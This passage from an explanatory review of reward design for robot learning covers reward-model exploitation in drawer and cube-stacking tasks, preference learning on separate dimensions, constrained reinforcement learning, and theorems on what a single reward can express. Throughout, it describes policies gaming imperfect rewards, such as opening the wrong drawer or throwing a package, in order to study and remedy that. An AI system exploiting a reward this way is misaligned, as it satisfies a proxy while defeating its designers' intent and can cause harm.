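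Luo and colleagues made their predictions for three arrangements before training. The decoy score in the last row is an average calculated from their separate figures for the two colours.

| Target's place, decoy | Score, target stacked | Score, decoy stacked | Predicted rise in decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| First, near-red | 0.55 | 0.67 | yes | 20% → 69% |
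| Second, near-red | 0.73 | 0.52 | no | 18% → 0% |
| First, near-red or blue | 0.67 | 0.45 | no | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held. The first two rows are especially convincing because they differ only in that the cubes have swapped places. In the first arrangement, training on true success removed the decoy stacks, so the rise to 69 percent came from Robometer's scores.

However, someone has to decide which episodes to compare the failures with. On the drawer task, Luo and colleagues compared wrong-object failures with the average over all episodes. The same comparison would have flagged all three stacking arrangements, because the overall averages there were only 0.30 to 0.34, and two of the three warnings would have been false. They avoided the false warnings by studying how the starting policy picked its cubes. The check was correct in all nine of their main studies, seven of them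 predicted in advance, but a designer with a new task would need to do a similar analysis. The designer must also have thought of the failure, since an outcome without a label can't be compared.

### Putting the other objects back

Opening the wrong drawer earns reward because Robometer responds to the sight of a drawer opening. Luo and colleagues removed the wrong drawer's movement from the images. After each simulated episode, they restored the simulator's state at each of the eight frames that Robometer receives, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and rendered the images again. The robot and the middle drawer, which the instruction named, kept their recorded positions in each frame. If the robot had pulled out the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer in its starting position throughout.

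With these pictures, the average score for the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the score for successes barely changed. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures occurred in 10.8 percent of trials with the resulting policies and 24.2 percent with the ordinary Robometer policies. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks no longer occurred and success rose from 19 to 82 percent.

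In one control, rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A second control used a simpler rule, a gate like those for the package and the throwing robot, which set the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. After training on this rule, the robot succeeded at the drawer task in only 25 of 512 episodes. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer by at least that much, so the rule removed almost all the reward for doing the task properly.

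The repair needs a simulator that can restore and redraw each scene, so it can't correct the scores of a robot that trains in the real world. A designer with such a simulator could often compute directly whether the robot completed the task, and the repaired reward did no better than that direct measure on the drawer task. The repair's advantage is that the designer only has to list the objects named in the instruction, rather than write a formula for each task.

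The procedure also assumes that the other objects don't matter. If the arm knocks over a vase on its way to the middle drawer, the procedure stands the vase up again before Robometer scores the episode, so breaking the vase doesn't change the robot's reward. The drawer results show a mild version of this problem, since the share of episodes in which the upper drawer opened still rose by 4.7 percentage points under the repaired reward. An instruction such as "clear the table" would be harder still, because it names none of the objects the robot has to move.

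For robots that train in the real world, better examples of failure may be more useful. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues adapted Robometer with recordings of failed attempts and used the adapted versions to train a real arm on three tasks. The failures came from a person guiding the arm, the robot's own policy, videos of human hands, or a simulator. Average success was 40 percent with the original Robometer and 60 to 73 percent with the adapted versions. In the cup-stacking task, some cups were already stacked at the start, and the original Robometer predicted that the task was about half done before any cup had moved. Training with the original model cut success on that task from 45 to 5 percent.

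That is encouraging, but Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared the trained policies by success rate, so their comparison can't show whether the adapted models would also stop a robot from learning to open the wrong drawer.

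## Several rewards or hard limits in place of one number

In the drawer experiment, a single score from Robometer had to cover both whether a drawer opened and whether it was the right drawer. A designer can instead score each quality of the behaviour separately, or replace some of the reward's penalties with limits on the penalised behaviour.

### Comparing recordings one quality at a time

Picking the better of two recordings overall, as people did to teach OpenAI's simulated robot a backflip, can be hard. Suppose a robot has to move toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula. In one recording it grabs the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in the other it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, avoid the problem by asking which recording is better on each of several named dimensions,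 such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. Their method has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of full recordings on each dimension.
2. A reward model takes a recording $\tau$ and the name of a dimension $l$, and outputs a score $r(\tau \mid l)$. Training fits the scores to people's choices through the formula below.
3. The reward model scores every recording on every dimension, and the system adds these scores to the robot's instruction as text. One attempt at the toast might carry the scores "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: −2.1", where 0 is average. The policy learns to reproduce each recorded movement from the instruction and its scores.
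4. When the robot is in use, the operator asks for high scores on the qualities that matter.

The formula for the second step gives the probability that a person prefers recording $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ on dimension $l$:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(\tau_1 \mid l) - r(\tau_2 \mid l)\right)}}$$

For example, a lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88 percent. The system never adds the dimensions together. It can also use poor recordings, because they show the policy what low hygiene looks like.

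Torne and colleagues tested the method on a real Franka arm in four tasks, running 20 trials of each method per task. The first comparison method in the table used one overall preference for each of the same pairs of recordings. The second used overall preferences on many more pairs, to make up for the extra labels that several dimensions produce. The last column shows results for a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts.

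| Task | Separate dimensions | Overall, same pairs | Overall, more pairs | Imitating successes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lay a table | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Plate toast | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Fold shorts | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

### Separate dimensions or better labels

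The number of labels explains little of this gap. For the toast, people gave about 1,480 labels on 295 pairs when they judged each dimension, and 1,492 labels when they judged only overall quality, yet the success rates were 0.70 and 0.10. (For the shorts, matching the number of labels would have cost too much, so the overall method got fewer labels but more of the annotators' time.)

The cube task somewhat exaggerates the average gap. The operator in this task has to tell the robot which of three bowls to use, and the policy with separate dimensions has a score for each bowl. A policy with one overall score has no input for this choice, and its cubes landed almost at random. Without this task, the averages still differ widely, at 0.73 for separate dimensions and 0.39 for overall preferences with more pairs.

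The rest of the gap could come from keeping the dimensions apart or from asking people clearer questions. Giving the policy only the average of the learned scores for all dimensions could tell these explanations apart, because the policy would still benefit from the clearer labels but not from the separation. Torne and colleagues did not run this experiment, though they ran a similar one in simulation. In a task that required putting two objects into the correct boxes in the correct order, a policy trained on averaged scores succeeded 18 percent of the time, against 84 percent for the full method. But that policy also learned by a different procedure, which weights each recording by its score. A second policy, which used the full method's procedure with one overall score, succeeded 79 percent of the time, so having only one number can't have been the main reason for the 18 percent result.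 The full method's 5-point lead over this second policy is within the margin of error.

Separation clearly helped in another simulated task, where the robot had to quickly put a nut on the right-hand peg of two. The demonstrations included fast and slow trips to the left peg but only slow trips to the right-hand one. When the operator requested both speed and the right-hand peg, the policy with separate dimensions took 253 steps on average, and the policy with one overall score took 392. A fast trip to the left peg may get about the same overall score as a slow trip to the right-hand one, so requesting a high score doesn't specify which to copy. Clearer labels, then, probably account for much of the gain on the real tasks, while separation lets the operator steer the robot and combine qualities that no single demonstration had.

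### Adding a safety objective to GRAPE

Two years earlier, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, had tuned robot policies for different objectives while still ranking attempts by one number. Their system splits a task into $S$ stages and has a language model write a cost function for each stage, covering things like collisions and the length of the path. The total score for an attempt $\zeta$ is

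$$R(\zeta) = 0.01\,\log \pi(\zeta) + 0.01\,e^{-(C_1 + \dots + C_S)} + 2\,I(\zeta)$$

where $\pi(\zeta)$ is the probability of the attempt under the current policy, $C_i$ is the cost of stage $i$, and $I$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Training makes high-scoring attempts more likely relative to low-scoring ones.

In one test, the robot had to put a white box into a black pot with an obstacle in the way. The policy tuned for task completion picked up the box and delivered it but hit the obstacle. For a safety version, Zhang and colleagues tightened the threshold on collision costs, and that policy went around the obstacle. The broader results, in percent of trials, were:

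| Policy | Collisions, real robot | Success, real robot | Collisions, simulation | Success, simulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before tuning | 53.3 | 34.6 | 66.5 | 27.5 |
| Tuned for task completion | 38.6 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 42.5 |
| Tuned for safety | 29.8 | 54.3 | 46.0 | 37.0 |

Tuning for completion alone reduced collisions, perhaps because a collision often ruins the attempt. The safety objective reduced them further but lowered success by 4 to 6 percentage points. The real robot still collided in 30 percent of trials.

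The printed formula seems unlikely to have produced this change. If the stage costs are zero or more, the safety term contributes at most 0.01, while success contributes 2. The safety term could then change the ranking only between attempts with the same outcome and nearly the same probability. Zhang and colleagues write that the weights make all three terms contribute comparably, but under this formula that would require some strongly negative costs.

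The two rates also don't determine how often the robot succeeded without a collision. With 54.3 percent success and 29.8 percent collisions, that share could be anywhere from 24.5 to 54.3 percent of trials. SafeLIBERO, a benchmark of simulated arm tasks with obstacles, reports it as the "safe success" rate, next to ordinary success. With obstacles close to the target object, the method in *SafeDojo* (2026) raised average safe success by 8.25 percentage points over the best competing method. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that such benchmarks are still scarce for robots that handle objects.

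### A limit in place of a penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning takes a cost, such as collisions or energy, out of the reward and sets a limit $d$ on its expected total. With reward $r_t$ and cost $c_t$ at step $t$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Call the first expectation $J_r$ and the second $J_c$. The usual way to solve the problem is to combine them in a formula called the Lagrangian:

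$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The number $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. *SafeDojo* uses a limit of 0.2 and an $\alpha$ of 0.05, with a cost based on the riskiest moments of each episode. If the average cost is 0.5, the multiplier rises by $0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.015$ at each update. If the cost falls to 0.1, the multiplier drops by 0.005 per update.

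A designer who uses a fixed penalty sets its weight before training and finds out afterward how much of the penalized behavior remains. Setting a limit instead lets the designer specify how much of that behavior is acceptable, and training then finds the weight needed to meet the limit.

The package example shows why this can be easier. There, a penalty for hard impacts produced a push only if it was between about 6.3 and 7.7. Now treat impact as a cost with a limit instead. The discounted cost is 0.298 for a throw and 0.018 for a push, and the expected returns without any penalty are 1.90 and 0.14. If the limit is 0.03, the best policy pushes 96 percent of the time and throws 4 percent of the time, which uses up the limit exactly:

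$$0.958 \times 0.018 + 0.042 \times 0.298 \approx 0.03$$

The multiplier settles near 6.3 without anyone having to guess it. If the limit is 0.02, throws drop below 1 percent. The designer therefore has more room for error, although the robot still occasionally throws a package.

### Testing limits against fixed penalties

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from GRAPE's, compared the two approaches on a simulated mobile robot with an arm. In computer-generated homes, the robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The study counted each violation as 1 and covered five kinds of unsafe behaviour: getting stuck or colliding in tight corners, hitting things the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see, damaging fragile objects near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

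All the policies in the table started from the same model, which had learned from demonstrations. "Cost" is the average number of violations per episode.

| Training | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Demonstrations only | 43.0% | 13.5 | 86.0% | 10.3 | 14.0% | 14.0 |
| Task reward only | 82.2% | 12.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
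| Fixed penalty | 75.0% | 4.8 | 91.8% | 7.5 | 45.0% | 18.2 |
| Adjusting multiplier | 86.5% | 1.9 | 92.8% | 0.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

Training on task reward alone made the robot fetch objects far more often, but it also tripled violations on that task. The fixed penalty reduced violations on two tasks but lowered success on both. The adjusting multiplier gave the highest success and the fewest violations on all three tasks.

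Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed penalties, since a single one might have been badly chosen. None that met the cost limit matched the success rate of the adjusting multiplier. Oddly, the policy with a limit succeeded more often than the one trained on task reward alone. A limit only rules out policies, so it can't raise the highest success rate a policy could reach. The extra success must come from chance or from easier learning, for instance because a robot that avoids corners gets stuck less often.

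Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *ECO*, where they trained BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 cm tall, to walk at 0.1 m/s. They tried nine fixed energy penalties, from 0.001 to 0.1, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Low penalties saved no energy, and high ones made the robot unstable and prone to falling. When they instead set a limit of 60 joules per 24-second episode, enforced with an adjusting multiplier, the robot met the limit and kept walking. On the physical robot, at similar speeds, this policy used 1.75 watts and the fixed-penalty policy used 3.91 watts.

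The Lagrangian is still a single number. At any moment, the algorithm maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and a designer who already knew the final $\lambda$ could have used it as the weight on an ordinary penalty. These experiments are therefore not evidence that a single reward couldn't express the task (the next section covers the theorems on that question). The method helps partly by finding $\lambda$ and partly by changing it during training. Huang and colleagues started $\lambda$ at zero, so the robot could begin learning to walk before energy use was penalised. The pouring and ManiSkill experiments suggested that a penalty applied from the start can keep a robot from discovering the task at all.

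### Who names the dimensions and sets the limits

Separate scores and limits cover only what somebody has thought of. Torne and colleagues say they fixed the dimensions in advance for three of their four real tasks, although elsewhere they describe annotators writing their own for the shorts task. For the toast task, annotators named the dimensions freely and produced 41 labels, many of them synonyms, which the researchers grouped into six topics.

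Letting people name dimensions as they go is a partial answer, because they can react to what the robot does. With the shorts, early comparisons were mostly about whether each fold happened. Once the robot could fold, people paid more attention to wrinkles and alignment. But a new complaint has no effect until it reaches the policy, which follows a fixed list of dimensions. The printed example instruction for laying the table has five: the placement of the large plate, small plate, cup and cutlery, and the formality of the setting. None covers carefulness, even though dropping the plates was a common fault of the policies trained only on success.

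Preferences also take time to collect. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, needed about a day to gather 200 rankings for one robot task. When people judge a pair of videos on several dimensions at once, they watch the pair only once, which reduced the time per label by a factor of about 1.85 in Torne and colleagues' measurements.

Constraints have the same gap. The energy limit for BRUCE did not measure how the gait looked, and when Huang and colleagues used it as the only constraint, the robot walked unnaturally. They added a second limit requiring the left and right legs to mirror each other. Adding three more limits, on self-collision, foot clearance and foot speed at contact, made the robot fall sooner, and none of the algorithms they tested met the self-collision limit. They therefore kept two constraints and left the other twelve terms in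 an ordinary weighted sum.

Training also has to include the hazards that the costs cover. When the SafeVLA team kept the same constraint method but trained in simple one-room scenes without the dangerous features, the cost of finding objects rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly worse than with the fixed penalty. The costs also give every violation the same weight of 1, so knocking a knife off a table adds no more to the total than bumping into a door.

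Someone must also choose the limits. The SafeVLA team set theirs at 20 percent of the cost the robot incurred when trained on task reward alone. Huang and colleagues tried 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and kept the lowest value at which the robot walked reliably. This is still trial and error, but the quantity has a physical meaning. An engineer can compare 60 joules with the capacity of a battery, but can interpret an energy weight of 0.03 only alongside the rest of the reward.

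### When a low average hides a severe episode

A limit on expected cost allows a robot to incur a very high cost occasionally if its costs are low the rest of the time. An average cost of 0.1 per episode could mean a minor bump with a cost of 1 every 10 episodes, or damage with a cost of 100 every 1,000 episodes.

If the target in the package example were so far away that a push took 300 steps, the return from pushing would fall to 0.019. With the same limit of 0.03 on average impact, the best policy would no longer push at all. It would throw one package in ten and leave the other nine where they are, for an expected return of 0.19. This policy meets the limit, but nobody would want a robot that behaves this way. If the limit applied to each episode separately, it would rule out throwing, and pushing would be the best choice again.

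In practice, a limit on average cost can also reduce severe episodes. SafeVLA reports that its policy had no episodes with a cost above 10, and that the cost of its worst episode was one thirty-fifth that of the worst episode under task reward alone. This probably describes one of the easier tasks, since the average for fetching was already 8.1. On tasks that were practically impossible, the policy trained on task reward alone kept trying and averaged 71.7 violations per episode, compared with 2.2 for the policy with the limit. These results are encouraging, but they were measured on particular test sets, and the constrained problem does not guarantee them.

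Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replace the average with the worst moment. They define a safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is negative whenever state $s$ violates a constraint, and learn an estimate of

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0}\; \gamma^t\,\ell(s_t)$$

starting from $s_0 = s$. If an episode has margins of 0.5, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6, their average is a comfortable 0.33, but the minimum is negative, so good moments can't make up for the bad one. Where the estimate indicates that the robot can stay safe, the policy trains on the task reward alone. Elsewhere it ignores the task and trains only to become safer. Across five navigation and arm tasks, this lowered the total safety cost by 57 percent on average compared with SafeVLA's method and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

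The cost fell by 57 percent but did not reach zero. Tayal and Nambi learn the safety estimate from limited data, and their learning rule still averages over chance events from one step to the next. The margin also comes from a vision-language model that rates camera images on several questions. For two of the navigation tasks, the questions cover how close the nearest obstacle is (weight 5), whether the robot is heading towards an obstacle (4) or touching one (5), how well the obstacle can be seen (2), and how much room there is to manoeuvre (3). The system adds up the answers using these weights, which Tayal and Nambi chose by hand.

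## What one number can express, and what designers leave out

A robot may earn a high return and still violate the task's intent for either of two reasons. Either no single reward could have expressed the task, and the designer needs separate scores or limits, or a suitable reward existed and the designer wrote a different one. In the second case, adding another number helps only if it measures what the first left out. Either fault could lead a robot to throw a package, so a video of the throw isn't enough to identify which one is responsible.

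### Three ways to move a package

Suppose a humanoid robot can deliver a package in three ways, each with invented scores from 0 to 10 for speed and for gentleness.

| Behaviour | Speed | Gentleness | Speed × gentleness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Throw | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Creep | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Push | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The designer wants the push. With a weight of $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on gentleness, the throw earns $10w$, creeping earns $10(1-w)$, and the push always earns 4. At least one of the first two earns 5 or more, so no value of $w$ makes the push score highest. Weights of −1 on both would, since the push would earn −8 and the others −10, but they would reward the robot for being slow and rough. If the push had scored 6 on both counts, any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would have worked.

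The push looks even worse when scores are averaged across deliveries. A robot that flips a coin before each delivery to decide whether to throw the package or creep averages 5 for speed and 5 for gentleness. Both averages are better than the push's scores, even though the robot throws half the packages.

A single reward can still rank the push highest if it isn't a weighted sum. If the designer multiplies the two scores within each delivery, the push earns 16, while the throw, the creep and the coin flip all earn 0. Averaging each score across deliveries before multiplying would instead give the coin flip $5 \times 5 = 25$, the highest reward. The gated package reward uses the first method at every time step.

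The product of total speed and total gentleness scores is not a sum of rewards for separate steps, so the program has to keep a running total of each, include both in the state, and give their product as the reward at the end. The robot then gets no reward until the delivery is over, which brings back the difficulties of sparse rewards.

### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

In 2004, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar signal, a single number received at each step. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the related claim that all the abilities of intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives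 as well as attitudes to risk, and they regard methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted combinations can't reach every solution, and the push is an example. They also argued that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. A method that handles lists therefore also handles single rewards, but a method for single rewards doesn't necessarily handle lists. An agent that learns about each objective separately can also adapt quickly when its user's priorities change. For example, the operator of Torne and colleagues' robot could request speed one day and hygiene the next.

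Vamplew and colleagues are right about weighted sums, but not every scalar is a weighted sum. The product in the table is a scalar, and the push scores highest on it. Their point about changing priorities is a good reason to keep the scores separate even where one number would be enough.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals one reward can represent.

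 They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are records of everything an agent observed and did, and between gambles over histories. One reward function can represent the preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: the preferences don't run in circles.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C with the same odds.
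4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 that depends only on $t$.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. With the fifth, the value $u$ of a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$ takes the familiar form

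$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The discount factor here may vary from step to step. Robot training usually fixes one value, which can represent fewer goals.

A limit on average impact violates independence, as the package figures from the previous section show. With a limit of 0.03, a designer must prefer the push (impact 0.018) to the throw (0.298), which exceeds the limit. If each is mixed with a 90 percent chance of standing still, the throwing gamble has an impact of 0.0298, just within the limit, and a return of 0.19, while the pushing gamble returns only 0.014. The designer now prefers the throwing gamble, and no single reward can represent both preferences. Hardly anyone who objects to throwing would want that reversal, so in this case the limit is also a poor statement of the intent.

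Some sensible preferences violate the fifth condition. Suppose the robot may push with either hand but shouldn't switch. The correct hand for the second step then depends on which hand it used in the first. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) gives an abstract version in which an agent must choose different actions in two states, in either order. Adding a record of the earlier choice to the state solves the problem.

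Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solved the same puzzle without changing the state, using two rewards with a threshold on each. One reward counts how often the agent takes the second action, and the other is the negative of that count. With a discount factor of 0.9, the count is 0 if the agent never takes that action, about 5 if it does so in one of the two states, and 10 if it does so in both. Requiring a count between 2 and 8 leaves exactly the acceptable policies. Miura proved that thresholds on enough rewards can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as an unacceptable one does. If the state can't be changed, several rewards can therefore express tasks that a single reward cannot.

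### The theorem on multi-objective tasks

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved the most general result about combining objectives. Let a task have reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_k$, and let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of $R_i$ under policy $\pi$. An objective is any rule that takes $J_1, \dots, J_k$ and ranks all policies. A single reward $R$ expresses the objective if it ranks every policy in the same order, with the same states, actions, dynamics, starting distribution and discount factor. The theorem is that if any such $R$ exists, then there are weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ for which

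$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

also expresses the objective. If no weighted sum produces the ranking, no scalar reward on the same states and actions does.

Except in degenerate cases, this rules out many natural objectives, such as maximising whichever expected total is lowest, or putting gentleness strictly first and using speed only to break ties. A weight of 1 on gentleness and 0.01 on speed ranks the three behaviours in the table correctly (10 for creeping, 4.04 for the push and 0.1 for the throw). But it also favours a policy that gives up 0.001 of average gentleness for one extra point of speed. A smaller weight on speed still favours such trades when the loss of gentleness is small enough.

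The theorem doesn't apply to a designer who wants a push every time. An objective in Skalse and Abate's sense depends only on expected totals, so one that increases with both speed and gentleness must rank the coin flip at (5, 5) above the push at (4, 4). Maximising the lower of the two totals also selects the coin flip. The theorem doesn't apply to the product reward either, because that reward depends on how the scores combine within a delivery and needs running scores in the state.

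The demand for a complete ranking of policies also matters. If the task is only to make one particular policy the best, a suitable reward always exists, provided the policy is deterministic and chooses its action from the current state alone. The designer can give a reward of 1 when the robot takes that policy's action and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate set this case aside because robot training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies sensibly. That is a fair reason to ask for more than the right optimum, but most designers don't need a complete ranking, since they don't care, for example, how the reward ranks two ways of falling over.

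Skalse and Abate also proved that a scalar reward usually can't express instructions about what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. A designer might similarly want the arm that launched boxes over a wall to always be able to reach the box again.

### What happens to the qualities nobody mentioned

A gated success bonus would be a suitable scalar reward for the package task, and it is easy to write once somebody has thought that the robot might throw the package. When a suitable scalar reward exists but the designer wrote a different one, the fault is that the designer left something out.

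In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed how much utility can be lost when a reward omits things a person cares about. In their model, the world has $L$ such attributes, and the person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so once resources are fully used, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute $i$ has a floor $b_i$ below which it can't fall. The robot receives a proxy for $U$ that includes fewer than $L$ attributes and rises with each one it includes. The robot keeps increasing this proxy towards its highest possible value.

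Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. The proof is that if one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

This is not necessarily a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. The second theorem shows when it causes real harm. It assumes that for every utility level $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Then, for every level $u$, every such proxy and every unmentioned attribute, optimisation eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below if that attribute's floor is low enough. The assumption is also necessary, because without it some proxy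 can be improved along some path without this harm.

In an invented example that meets the condition, a robot's utility is $v + g$, where $v$ is its speed and $g$ is its gentleness, and the two must satisfy $e^v + e^g \le 20$. The proxy includes only speed. The robot starts at $v = g = 2.30$.

| Floor on gentleness | Final speed | Final gentleness | Utility |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (start) | 2.30 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
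| 0 | 2.94 | 0 | 2.94 |
| −10 | 3.00 | −10 | −7.00 |
| −100 | 3.00 | −100 | −97.00 |

Speed never rises by more than 0.7, but gentleness can fall all the way to its minimum. If the worst a robot can do is scuff a cardboard box, leaving gentleness out of the reward does little harm. If the box holds wine glasses or a person is nearby, that minimum is much lower.

The assumption that attributes compete often fails for robots. A humanoid that falls over stops making progress, so a reward for walking speed encourages some balance even if it has no term for balance. But gentleness does compete with speed in the package task, and a careful grasp competes with a quick shove.

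Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute the proxy leaves out, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard to enforce when the set of attributes is large and unknown. The other is to let the person update the proxy as the robot works, so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at the moment. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and lets the person change its proxy. If the robot may waste resources, switching it off at once gives the best worst-case guarantee. The Reward Design Agent's rounds of recording and revision resemble the second remedy, with GPT-5 in the person's place. They have the advantage of taking place in a simulator, where a mistake harms nobody.

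### A designer who never imagined throwing

A designer may omit something as obvious as throwing because of how they imagine the robot. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, trace many omissions to this cause. The designer expects outcomes such as "the box reaches the target" and "the robot never enters this state", and chooses a reward that would produce them if the robot worked as imagined. Mechergui and Sreedharan call the reward misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for the real robot violates an expectation.

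The robot a designer imagines and the real one can provably differ so much that no reward works for both. In one example, a designer has confused two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. Any reward that sends the imagined robot to the safe state makes the real robot press the unsafe switch.

The example depends on how rewards work in their model. Each reward attaches to a state and an action, and the robot can't act in the end states, so the designer can reward only pressing a switch. A reward for arriving in the safe state would work for both robots. The same problem could arise with a package if the designer believed that pushing high on the box slides it and pushing low tips it over, when the reverse was true. Every reward based only on hand height would then fail on one of the two robots, but a reward for keeping the box upright would work for both.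 Rewarding results is safer in this respect than rewarding methods, but that is a problem when the method is part of the intent.

Suppose a designer never imagined that the humanoid could throw the box. The designer assumes the box can't leave the floor, and so expects it to stay there whatever the reward. Penalizing the robot when the box is airborne would stop the real robot from throwing it and change nothing for the imagined one, so one reward suits both and the impossibility theorem doesn't apply. But the designer has no reason to write that penalty, and checking the reward against the imagined robot would never reveal that it was missing.

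Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm addresses this by using the written reward and the designer's mental model to list every state that no optimal policy would visit under that model, any of which might be forbidden. If the real robot can't reach its goals without entering one of these states, the algorithm asks the designer whether to avoid it. A package in flight would be on the list, so the robot would either deliver the box without throwing it, or the algorithm would ask the designer first.

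On five kinds of grid world with up to 144 cells, the algorithm needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average and took less than four minutes. But Mechergui and Sreedharan gave it a full description of the designer's beliefs. Nobody has such a description for a humanoid, which also has far too many possible states to list.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. A designer tests a reward in some training environment, so the reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in situations that occur there and poor evidence for other situations.

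They make this precise with a formula for how likely a designer is to write the weights $\tilde w$ when the intended weights are $w^*$:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\tau)\,\big]\Big)$$

Here $\tilde M$ is the training environment, $\tau$ is an episode the robot produces there when following $\tilde w$, and $\phi(\tau)$ lists the episode's features, such as time spent on grass. The number $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Under this model, designers are likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intent, given the reward the designer wrote.

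Suppose a designer rewards a robot for moving a box quickly, in a simulator where the box is too heavy to throw. The designer might not care whether the box flies, or might want to subtract 10 if it does. Because the box never flies in training, the designer would be equally likely to write this reward with either intent. If the two intents started out equally probable, they remain so. Now suppose the robot encounters a box light enough to throw. Throwing it scores 10 under the first intent and 0 under the second, while pushing it scores 4 under both. Throwing has the higher average score, 5 compared with 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among the likely intents, so it chooses pushing, which scores at least 4, over throwing, which could score 0.

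"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on maps where the designer had considered only dirt, grass and a target, and the robot later met lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava. A robot that used inverse reward design reliably avoided it when it had a direct indicator for each type of terrain. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could recognize only the three original types.

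Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot avoids pleasant surprises as well as bad ones, and that it needs a set of possible intents that includes something close to the true one. The humanoid's throw poses a more basic problem, because the robot threw the package in the simulator for which Eureka wrote the reward. Inverse reward design assumes that a reward works well in its own training environment, so the method would treat the throw as evidence that the designer approves of throwing.

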